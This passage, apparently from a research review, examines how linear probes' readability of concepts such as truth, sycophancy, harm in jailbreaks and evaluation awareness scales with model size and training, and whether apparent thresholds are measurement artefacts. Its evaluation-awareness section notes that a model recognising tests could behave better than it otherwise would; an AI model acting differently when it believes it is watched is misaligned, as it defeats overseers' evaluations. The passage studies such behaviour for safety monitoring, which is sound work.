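The curve looks gradual on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, half of the fall happens by about 3 billion, in the first 4% of the range.

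The error also falls less regularly from one model to the next than the formula suggests, and it rose between one pair of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the formula to just two neighbouring sizes, they got values of $\alpha$ from −0.08 (a slight worsening) to 0.57 (a rapid improvement). The estimates stabilised only when the largest model had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

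### The label law

The size law gives the error with plenty of labels, which Wu and Wei call the floor. With no labels, a probe can only guess, and its error is 0.5. The error for $D$ labels must therefore lie between the two:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 - E(N)) \times (\text{share of the distance not yet covered})$$

Wu and Wei tried six functions for this share and chose $D_0/(D + D_0)$, which equals 1 with no labels and approaches 0 as labels accumulate. $D_0$ is the number of labels at which the share is one half and a probe is halfway from chance to the floor. They fitted $D_0$ separately for each Qwen2.5 model and got about 8,200 labels for the smallest and 240 for the largest.

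On logarithmic axes, $D_0$ falls with model size at a slope of −0.51, with a standard error of 0.15. Wu and Wei rounded this to −1/2, which means $D_0 = B/\sqrt{N}$ for some constant $B$. Putting that into the formula and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $\sqrt{N}$ gives the label law:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 - E(N))\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

For CC++ on truth, $B$ is 3,400. The 7-billion model actually has 7.6 billion parameters, so the square root term is $\sqrt{7.6}$, or 2.76, and its floor is 0.095. With 10,000 labels, the fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 27,600), or 0.11, and the predicted error is 0.095 + 0.405 × 0.11, or 0.14. Its measured error didn't drop to 0.15 until about 16,000 labels, so the prediction is slightly too low.

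Such misses are common. The formula's typical error over the 70 combinations of model and label budget is 0.030, and the worst is 0.115. Fitting a separate $D_0$ for each model lowers the typical error to 0.017. The square root also understates how much model size matters here. It implies that the largest model needs a twelfth as many labels as the smallest to get halfway, but in the separate fits it needs only about a thirty-fourth as many. Nor does $D_0$ fall steadily as models grow, since it rises from 975 at 3 billion parameters to 2,132 at 7 billion. The ordinary linear probe's error falls more gradually with labels, and Wu and Wei had to raise both $B$ and $D\sqrt{N}$ to the power 0.61 to fit it.

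The label law is a rough approximation, but small models clearly have a higher floor and need more labels to get near it. A small label budget can therefore make a smooth trend look like a threshold.

### Differences between families and concepts

The size law has the same form in all five families, with different slopes. The table gives the results for CC++ on truth.

| Family | Sizes tested | Largest ÷ smallest | $\alpha$ | Error after doubling the size | Largest distance from the line | $B$ |
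|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.41 | × 0.76 | 0.018 | 404 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.34 | × 0.79 | 0.015 | 1,252 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.22 | × 0.86 | 0.012 | 3,427 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.17 | × 0.89 | – | 2,848 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.10 | × 0.93 | 0.006 | 1,449 |

The evidence for a power law is much stronger in some model families than in others. OLMo-3 has only two models, so a line fits them perfectly whether or not a power law holds. Ministral-3 is also a weak test, with three models spanning a factor of 3.6 in size. The evidence comes mostly from Qwen2.5, with some support from Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. In these three families, the power law also predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

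Model size is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Wu and Wei tested a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. The ordinary linear probe had an error of 0.044, between the values on the model family's trend line for 35 billion parameters (0.028) and 3 billion (0.089).

Across concepts, the slopes on Qwen2.5 vary by more than a factor of two.

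| Concept (CC++, Qwen2.5) | $A$ | $\alpha$ | Error after doubling the size | Largest distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.41 | × 0.75 | 0.012 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.41 | × 0.75 | 0.011 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.22 | × 0.86 | 0.012 |
| Harm inside a jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.21 | × 0.87 | 0.023 |
| Harm inside a prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.19 | × 0.88 | 0.012 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.16 | × 0.89 | 0.023 |

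Policy violation follows its fitted line least closely. Models lie 0.016 from the line on average, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 for the other concepts. Wu and Wei suspect that the labels cause the poor fit, because they come from a mixture of human votes, listed categories and language-model judges. Policy violation also improves least with model size. On Gemma-4, its $\alpha$ is only 0.04, so doubling the model's size reduces the error by less than 3%.

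The harm results show that readability depends heavily on the surrounding text. The jailbreak set uses mostly the same requests as the general harm set, but its fitted error is about three times as high at 1 billion parameters and nearly eight times as high at 72 billion. Some of this gap comes from the fifth of the jailbreak examples that encode the request, for instance by replacing letters with digits, so the words that reveal the harm don't appear in plain text. Requests inside jailbreaks still become easier to read as models grow, but their fitted error falls by only about 59% from 1 to 72 billion parameters, compared with about 83% for plain requests.

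Boxo and colleagues' deception threshold has a problem, which is that small models may not have known the right answers. The sycophancy set may only partly avoid this problem. Wu and Wei kept only pairs of statements that a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged correctly, answering "yes" to the true one and "no" to the false one. If every model knew these facts, better knowledge couldn't explain the falling error. But only about one in eight of the truth pairs passed this filter, and a model that answered "yes" at random 85% of the time would judge about as many correctly (0.85 × 0.15 = 0.13). Many of the "known" facts could therefore be lucky guesses, and the fall in error may still partly reflect what the larger models know.

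### Do the laws extend to transfer?

A probe can improve smoothly on examples like those it was trained on while its ability to transfer to other kinds changes abruptly. Wu and Wei never trained a probe on one of their data sets and tested it on another, and they ran no control tasks.

The truth and sycophancy sets come closest to testing transfer, because their test facts involve different relations from their training facts. For example, a probe might be trained on where people were born and tested on whom they married. It therefore can't succeed by learning each relation separately, though a few test items have shortcuts. On people's given names, a classifier that uses only the text of the statement, without a language model, reaches an AUROC of 0.85, presumably because the right answer often resembles the full name.

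However, every statement in the truth set is affirmative, so a probe could do well just by detecting how closely a person and an answer are associated. The alignment of truth directions that Marks and Tegmark saw between 13 and 70 billion parameters could therefore happen suddenly without affecting the size law.

### Evaluation awareness

Researchers have tested transfer across model sizes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and the results are much less regular. This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better than it otherwise would. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law. Manek (2026) disputes this in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale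 in Open-Weight Language Models*.

Both studies used nearly the same method. They computed a difference-of-averages direction from 203 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. They then used that direction to rank 400 prompts from a separate data set, some typical of tests and others of ordinary use, and reported the best layer's score.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that AUROC moved further from 0.5 as size increased. Their evidence for a power law is a smoothed trend line, with no exponent and no measure of fit. A rising power law also couldn't continue for long, because AUROC's distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5. Of the four families in the main analysis, only Gemma-3 has more than two sizes. The researchers left out Qwen because they suspected its training data included test questions,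 and their appendix reports that the Qwen models don't follow the trend.

Manek tested 11 models, including Qwen. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the start of the model to 1 at the end.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
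| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

With 200 prompts of each kind, these scores have a standard error of about 0.025. The difference between the 14B and 32B Qwen models could easily be noise, but the drop from 3B to 7B and the decline in Gemma 2 are too large to be noise. The Qwen drop may be specific to the 7B model, which also scored below the trend in Wu and Wei's truth data. Manek also tested whether the models had memorised the prompts, by having them complete the text and by measuring how well they predicted it, and found no signs of memorisation.

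Neither study found a steady rise in Qwen 2.5, the one family they share. One treats this as a reason to exclude Qwen, and the other as a reason to reject the power law. They used different generations of Gemma, so a rise in Gemma-3 and a fall in Gemma 2 can both be real. Together, the results don't support a single power law across families.

Manek also found that the best layer moves from near the end of smaller Qwen and Gemma models towards the start of larger ones. Manek suggests, cautiously, that larger models may recognise the overall context earlier in processing. At least one of the models has a simpler explanation. The 14B Qwen model has 48 layers, so its best depth of 0.02 is layer 1, and Manek recorded activations before each layer processed them. If the numbering is as the paper describes, the activations there are the embeddings of individual tokens, and their average depends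 only on which words a prompt contains. The probe direction would come only from the embeddings of the answer letters, such as "A" and "B", which have nothing to do with evaluation. The AUROC of 0.754 at that layer would then reflect a difference in vocabulary between the two sets of prompts. A word-counting baseline on the same 400 prompts would help to test this.

### Semantic roles, place and time

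Semantic roles describe who did what to whom, when and where. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four models from scratch, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters outside the embeddings. They gave each model a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", and trained a linear probe to mark the words that answer it. They scored the probe by F1, which measures how well the marked words overlap with the correct ones.

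The probe beat the same probe on a model with random weights by 12.1, 14.3, 18.1 and 18.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The gap grew gradually and then levelled off, possibly because the largest model was trained on too little text (fewer than two tokens per parameter).

But Griffiths and Musolesi also let the token embeddings adjust to the task, which helped the probe. In a stricter test, they adjusted only the embedding of the marker that separates question from sentence, and report a statistically significant effect at the two largest sizes. In this test, the effect might first appear between 3 and 19 million parameters, or it might be present in the smaller models but too weak to detect.

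Place and time are an older example. In 2023, as Wu and Wei recount, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the probes predicted both more accurately in the larger models. Three sizes are enough to show an improvement, but they give little evidence of whether it is smooth or sudden.

### Missing onsets

Most of these studies can show how a concept becomes more readable as models grow, but not how it first becomes readable, because it was already partly readable in the smallest model they tested. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had an AUROC of 0.82 for truth in Wu and Wei's data and 0.71 for evaluation awareness in Manek's. Even Griffiths and Musolesi's 0.4-million-parameter model scored well above its random copy on the looser test.

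The size law can't hold all the way down, either. For truth on Qwen2.5, the predicted error reaches 0.5, which is pure guessing, at

$$N = \left(\frac{0.147}{0.5}\right)^{1/0.216} \approx 0.0035$$

or about 3.5 million parameters. Below that size the formula gives errors worse than chance, so the real curve must depart from it somewhere below half a billion parameters. It might flatten out gently or fall off a cliff, and Wu and Wei's models are all too large to tell.

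One study did include a model on which the probe scored near chance, and it found a jump. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) tested whether a probe can predict, before a model answers, whether the model can recall a fact such as the director of a film. The study counted a fact as known if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than among the least likely 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. The table gives the test results for four Pythia models.

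| Pythia model | AUROC | Accuracy from always guessing the commoner label | Probe's gain over that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.551 | 0.822 | 0.000 |
| 1.4B | 0.842 | 0.803 | 0.028 |
| 6.9B | 0.857 | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| 12B | 0.846 | 0.674 | 0.120 |

The same probes show a jump followed by a plateau in one column and a steady rise in another. The AUROC column is the better guide because the other measure can rise even when the probe is no better at ranking known facts above forgotten ones. Larger models know more of the facts, so the two labels become more balanced and always guessing the more common one works less well. This leaves the probe more room to improve on that guess.

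Tamoyan and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum size before this signal appears. Their data are consistent with that, but the 1.4B model has about 60 times as many non-embedding parameters as the 70M model. AUROC could have risen steadily or jumped anywhere in that range. Running the same probes on Pythia's 160M, 410M and 1.0B models would help show which.

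## Can the way of measuring create or hide a threshold?

Tamoyan and colleagues' probes showed a jump on one score and a steady rise on another, so whether a study reports a threshold can depend on the choice of score. Researchers who study what language models can do when prompted have argued about this since 2022. Their dispute shows one way gradual progress can look sudden. Probe studies mostly avoid that problem but have several others.

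### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). They gave models a few worked examples in the prompt, then a new problem, and counted an ability as emergent if models did no better than random guessing up to some size and much better beyond it. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), they documented over 100 such abilities. Arithmetic, for instance, appeared at about 13 billion parameters.

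Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a score such as exact match can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Exact match gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability $p^{10}$.

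| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 points of exact match, while the smaller step from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49. On a test of 100 questions, the model at 0.50 would most likely get none right and seem to lack the ability. Counting wrong tokens would show its progress, and so would measuring small success rates more finely. Hu and colleagues (2024) built a method for such finer measurement, called PassUntil, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) credits it with making a large model's success rate predictable from smaller models.

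But exact match doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested their checkpoints on 12 data sets. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. At equal loss, the three models scored about the same.

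On eight of the data sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they were no better than random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were the MMLU exam questions, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and two sets of school maths problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which improved only once the loss had passed the same point. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

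$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but it never got better than 0.75. The models were presumably becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right one. A smooth curve on a continuous measure can therefore reflect progress on something other than the ability in question.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If all models train on the same number of tokens, loss falls with model size $N$ roughly as

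$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$, $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. An ability that needs a loss below $\eta$ then appears only in models larger than $N_0(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$, although loss itself changes smoothly.

However, Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat and then climb gradually, rather than jumping. The climb is still hard to predict from the flat part. The evidence is weakest for the maths problems, where exact match matters most, because they scored these by exact match and didn't apply the continuous measures. The multiple-choice format can't explain the flat stretch, since scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. They suspect the difference is due to how hard the questions are.

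Work from 2026 hasn't settled the question. *Forecasting Downstream Performance* cites DataDecide, a test bed on which continuous measures made MMLU and four other benchmarks over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the computing power. But DataDecide is about predicting which of two training corpora will produce the better large model, and those predictions can be right even if no one knows when a model will rise above chance.

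The best recent evidence for real jumps comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study followed Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten seeds per size, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a different time for each seed.

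Probability is continuous, but it can still exaggerate a jump. If a model's log-odds for the right token (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) rise steadily from −4 to 4, the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.98, and about half of that rise happens in the middle quarter of the time. Baherwani and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that control which earlier tokens it draws on. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. This recovered most of the later performance, which shows that something inside the model had changed between the two checkpoints, however performance is scored.

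*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test that both sides could accept. Researchers score models of several sizes with the original pass-or-fail measure and with a continuous one, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. They fit a curve to the small models' continuous scores, use it to predict the model size at which the jump should appear, and compare that with the size at which it does. If the continuous score itself jumps, pass-or-fail scoring can't be the cause.

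Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the debate about metrics misses the point, because an ability is emergent if it arises from many simple parts working together and can't be reduced to what each part does. An ability that is emergent in this sense could appear gradually or suddenly, so the definition doesn't help determine which happens.

### What carries over to probes

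Exact match is mostly irrelevant to probes. A probe for truth makes one decision per statement, so there is no chain of ten tokens to get right. AUROC is gentler still. Suppose a probe's scores for true and for false statements each follow a normal distribution, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As $d$ goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, AUROC goes from 0.50 to 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. If the two groups move apart steadily, AUROC rises at once and then levels off. It has no long flat start like the one exact match produces.

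The levelling off is also a distortion, because AUROC can't exceed 1. If a probe's error halves with each larger model, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, its AUROC rises from 0.6 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. This steady improvement looks like a leap followed by a plateau when plotted as AUROC, so Wu and Wei plot probe error on a logarithmic scale instead. The ceiling can also be well below 1. If a tenth of the labels in each class are wrong, even a perfect probe scores only 0.90.

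Pass marks are more misleading because they can make a gradual improvement look sudden. Some studies count a concept as readable once accuracy reaches, say, 60%. Five models with accuracies of 56, 58, 59, 61 and 63% are then recorded as three failures and two successes. A significance test also acts as a pass mark, and so does checking a plot for two separate clusters.

The choice of pass mark also determines where the threshold falls. Wu and Wei's size law for truth on Qwen2.5 is a smooth curve that crosses a pass mark of 0.85 at about 0.9 billion parameters, 0.90 at 6 billion, and 0.95 at nearly 150 billion, which is larger than any model they tested.

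The choice of layer can also distort a comparison across model sizes. Wu and Wei trained an ordinary linear probe for truth on every layer of the Qwen2.5 models, with 100,000 labels each.

| Qwen2.5 model | Best layer | Extra error from using the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 27 of 36 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 19 of 28 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 31 of 48 | 0.022 |
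| 32B | 45 of 64 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 64 of 80 | 0.018 |

Probing only the last layer makes small models look worse than they are, which adds 0.066 to the apparent improvement from the smallest model to the largest. Probing the same layer number in every model makes large models look worse, because layer 16 is the best layer of the 0.5B model but only a fifth of the way through the 72B model. Probes on the first layer were close to chance at every size.

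For truth, measuring at a fixed fraction of the model's depth would be a reasonable compromise, because the best layer is always between 64% and 80% of the way through. This would not work for evaluation awareness, because Manek found no such stable depth for it.

Searching all the layers can also favour larger models, which usually have more layers and so more chances of a lucky score. If AUROC had a standard error of 0.04 and the layers were independent, the best of 24 useless layers would score about 0.58 on average, and the best of 80 about 0.60. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one set of examples and testing it on another, as Ravulapalli and colleagues did.

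### How a small label budget makes a threshold

The number of labelled examples may matter most, because small models need more of them. The calculation below illustrates how large the effect can be, using Wu and Wei's label law for truth. Its values come from their fitted equation for the CC++ probe and are not measurements.

Take the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.49 billion parameters, and 1,000 labels. With unlimited labels its error would be about 0.17. The share of the distance from chance still to cover is

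$$\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}} = \frac{3{,}427}{3{,}427 + 1{,}000 \times 0.7} = 0.83$$

so the predicted error is 0.17 + 0.33 × 0.83, or 0.44, and the AUROC is 0.56. The same steps for two larger models and a larger budget give the rest of the table.

| Qwen2.5 model | AUROC with 1,000 labels | AUROC with 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 7B | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 72B | 0.82 | 0.94 |

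If the pass mark is 0.70, a researcher with 1,000 labels would report that truth is unreadable at 0.5 and 7 billion parameters but readable at 72 billion. With a million labels, the same researcher would find truth readable in all three models and report no threshold. According to the equation, the apparent threshold is at about 10 billion parameters with 1,000 labels and about 2 billion with 3,000. With 300 labels, even the 72B model scores below 0.70.

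The equation's typical error is 0.030, so the 7B model's 0.68 is too close to the pass mark to tell whether the model passes. But the smallest and largest models differ by 0.26 at 1,000 labels, and some of that gap would remain even if the equation made its largest error (0.115) on both models in opposite directions.

Wu and Wei's measurements show the same pattern without the equation. They used their learning curves to find how many labels each model needs to reach an AUROC of 0.80 on truth.

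| Qwen2.5 model | Labels needed for an AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | 310,000 |
| 1.5B | 11,000 |
| 3B | 3,100 |
| 7B | 6,200 |
| 14B | 2,100 |
| 32B | 4,700 |
| 72B | 480 |

With 1,000 labels and a pass mark of 0.80, truth is readable only in the 72B model. With 10,000 labels, it is readable in every model from 3B upwards. With 4,000 labels there is no single size threshold, because truth is readable in the 3B, 14B and 72B models but not in the 7B or 32B models.

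Small models need more labels even though their activations are narrower, which leaves the probe fewer weights to learn. Teo and colleagues' learning-theory bound also gets worse as width increases. In Wu and Wei's data, the probe on the largest model had about 30 times as many weights as the one on the smallest, yet it learned faster. Presumably true and false statements lie further apart in the larger model, by enough to make up for the extra weights.

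A simpler probe reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 32 labels on the 72B model, the ordinary linear probe had an AUROC up to 0.28 higher than CC++. But the linear probe needed about 1,800 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score on the smallest model, and only 15 on the largest.

Researchers can check whether a probe had too few labels by plotting a learning curve, with the probe trained on a quarter, a half and all of the available labels. If the score is still rising at the end, a low value is due to too few labels rather than to the model. A flat curve near chance is less conclusive, because a small model's curve can start out almost flat and rise only with more labels.

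### Deception, emotion and binding again

If Boxo and colleagues trained each deception probe on four fifths of a model's 400 arguments, each probe had only 320 labels. We can then ask what a smooth law would predict with so few labels.

Wu and Wei's fit for the ordinary linear probe on truth is the closest comparison. It requires the error at 1 billion parameters with unlimited labels, which is roughly 0.2 based on their results. With 320 labels, the fit gives an AUROC of about 0.67 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.71 at 3 billion, 0.75 at 7 billion and 0.78 at 14 billion. Wu and Wei fitted this curve to base models. The versions of Qwen2.5 trained to follow instructions, which are better suited to writing arguments on request, scored about 0.08 higher on average than the curve predicted. Accuracy would be about 5 to 8 points lower than AUROC.

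These figures resemble Boxo and colleagues' layer-by-layer results, which rise from under 0.7 to 0.8. A smooth trend measured with few labels could produce that pattern without a threshold, but it couldn't easily explain the fall to chance that the paper's abstract reports for 1.5 billion parameters. If that result is right, it must have another cause, such as small models not knowing the answers.

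A decisive experiment would rule that out and raise the number of labels from about 100 to 10,000 or more. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 0.5 while the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose, the threshold would be hard to attribute to the way of measuring.

For emotion, the choice of layer is a more likely cause. Teo and colleagues probed only the last layer. If emotion behaves like truth, this would lower AUROC by about 0.035 more in a 0.5-billion-parameter model than in a 7-billion one. That could widen a gap but not create a large one, and the mixture of model families remains the bigger problem. Probing all seven Qwen2.5 models, with the layer chosen separately for each, would show whether width matters. If there is a real minimum width of 2,000, probe performance should jump between the 1.5- and 3-billion models and change little below that.

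The binding threshold is the least likely to be a product of how it was measured, because Ravulapalli and Chadha report accuracies rather than just passes and failures, and the choice of layer doesn't explain the 410M model's failure.

Measuring accuracy in log-odds doesn't remove the jump either. The log-odds rise by about 2.4 as accuracy goes from the baseline of 0.167 to 0.68. With 200 test trials, at most about 0.3 of this rise could have gone undetected in the 410M model, so nearly all of it happens between 410M and 1.0B.

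The main doubt about this threshold is whether the probes had too few labels. Each probe in the earlier study had only 200 training trials, which would be eight per action word if the study used a pool of 25 words, as the newer one did. But for a shortage of labels to explain the jump, it would have to affect binding probes much more strongly than truth probes. Between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the number of labels an ordinary truth probe needs to get halfway to its best score falls by a factor of 4.5. That reduction would take a probe from 9% of the way to its best score on the smaller model to at most about 31% on the larger one. The binding probe went from almost nothing to its plateau over a smaller change in model size.

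The plateau itself may be an artefact. Since its height depends on the group's method, it could hide further gains between 1.0B and 6.9B.

This threshold is also the easiest to check, because the pairings are invented and a program can generate as many labelled trials as needed. If a probe on Pythia-410M still can't beat 0.167 at any layer after training on 20,000 trials, a shortage of labels isn't the reason.

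### Jumps that averages hide

Averaging over concepts can also hide sudden jumps. Suppose researchers test ten concepts on eleven model sizes, and each concept's AUROC jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 between a different pair of neighbouring sizes. The average AUROC then rises in a straight line, by 0.04 at every step, even though each concept improved suddenly.

Baherwani and colleagues tested their models on single prompts because the time of the jump varied slightly between prompts. They also trained a one-layer model on an artificial task with 16 outputs, each of which depended on three of the 16 input bits. The total error fell in abrupt steps, and when they measured the error for each output separately, they found that a step occurred when the model learned one of the outputs. If there were thousands of outputs, the steps would blur into a smooth decline in the total error.

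A single data set can hide jumps in the same way. Wu and Wei's truth statements cover 37 relations, from birthplaces to political parties. Suppose one relation makes up 3% of the test statements and its AUROC jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 between two model sizes. The overall score would move by roughly 0.012, and some models already lie at least that far from the fitted line. Individual relations could therefore appear suddenly without contradicting the size law, as long as they don't all appear at the same model size.

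To find out, researchers would have to score each relation separately. An overall AUROC of 0.7 could mean that every relation is near 0.7, or that half are at 0.5 and half at 0.9. Splitting the data makes each score noisier, but a relation with 500 true and 500 false test statements would still have a standard error of only about 0.02, so a jump from 0.5 to 0.9 would be easy to see. Wu and Wei's test set of 36,000 examples is large enough for this, at least for the more common relations.

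## When in training do concepts become linearly readable, and how fast?

During training, grammar generally becomes readable before facts do. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, for a million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes to label words with properties such as part of speech. About 97% of the improvement on these linguistic probes came in the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model needed over half of the training to reach 97% of its best score.

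The researchers tested facts and common sense using the model's predictions rather than probes. For facts, they blanked out a word, such as a person's profession, and checked whether the model filled it in correctly. For common sense, they mostly checked which of two sentences the model assigned a higher probability, such as "Money can be used for buying cars" and the same sentence with "stars" instead of "cars". This difference in method probably doesn't explain the delay, because they also tested grammar by comparing pairs of sentences, and most of those tests reached 97% at least as quickly as the probes did.

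Part of the delay may come from measuring progress as the number of steps needed to reach a given share of the best score. A probe that starts at 0.70 and ends at 0.95 reaches 97% of its best score after 89% of its rise, while a test that starts at zero reaches that share only after 97% of its rise. If both approached their final scores at the same exponential rate, the test would take about 1.6 times as long as the probe. The reported gap is at least 2.5-fold, so this would explain only part of it.

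These figures show when a rise is nearly over, not when it starts or how steep it is. Measuring those requires many checkpoints from early in training, which Pythia and OLMo provide.

### Word categories in Pythia

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied when a model starts to sort words by meaning. It looked at the readout, the table of weights that scores every possible next token. The table has one row per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the last layer's activation.

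The rows are weights, so a probe trained on them doesn't test linear decodability in the usual sense. But a row has the same dimension as an activation, so a direction that separates the rows for animal words from those for other words is also a direction in activation space. Moving an activation along that direction raises the scores of animal words together.

The 35 categories came from WordNet, a database that sorts words into broad classes such as animals. For each one, He and colleagues trained a probe on two thirds of the rows to tell the category's tokens from all others, then tested it on the rest. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on members and on non-members, so guessing gives 0.5. A category's onset is the first checkpoint at which accuracy is at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above its value at step 0, provided it stays there for the next two checkpoints.

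In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy rose from 0.50 at random initialization to 0.87 at the end of training. All 35 onsets came between steps 128 and 1,000, with 19 at step 256. For 33 categories, the largest gain between neighbouring checkpoints also fell in that interval. If the largest gains had been spread at random across the study's 32 checkpoints, only three or four would have fallen there.

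The result held up well against the controls. By step 512, the probes for 33 categories outperformed almost all probes trained on random sets of tokens with similar frequency, length and form. A more serious worry was that different forms of one word, such as "dog" and "Dog", could appear in both the training and test sets. When He and colleagues kept all forms of a word in the same set, 34 categories were still readable by step 1,000. The remaining category, words for relations, stayed at 0.5 throughout, so its original score had come entirely from words repeated across the two sets.

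The pattern was similar in Pythia-1B, although the researchers didn't repeat the random-token controls there. Onsets ranged from step 128 to step 2,000, and 33 categories again had their largest gain in that range. The median onset was step 512, one checkpoint later than in the smaller model.

They also probed activations directly for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the probe should output "plural". On the last layer of Pythia-6.9B, the probe was nearly perfect by step 512, while a probe given only the words of the prompt stayed near chance. Another probe, which identified who receives an object in a short story about two or three people, was already 93% accurate at step 0, before any training.

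### Is that fast?

The interval from step 128 to step 1,000 is 0.6% of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, so on a linear time axis all 35 categories seem to appear at once, right at the start. On a logarithmic axis, the onsets spread over more than a sixth of the width, because the interval covers about three of the roughly 17 doublings between step 1 and the end of training.

The linear axis shows how much of the training budget a change takes up, which matters to someone deciding when to inspect a model. On the logarithmic axis, the width of a change shows by what factor the model's total training grew during the change. This makes early and late changes easier to compare, but it gives the interval from step 1 to step 2 as much room as the interval from step 70,000 to step 140,000. The logarithmic axis also can't include step 0, so the share of the axis that a change occupies depends on where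 the axis begins.

How early and how quickly a concept becomes readable can also depend on the training settings, as well as on the concept. He et al. trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate, which sets how much its weights change at each update. Multiplying this rate by four moved the peak of the readout's typical component from step 64 to step 32, and dividing it by four moved the peak to step 128.

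### What is training working on?

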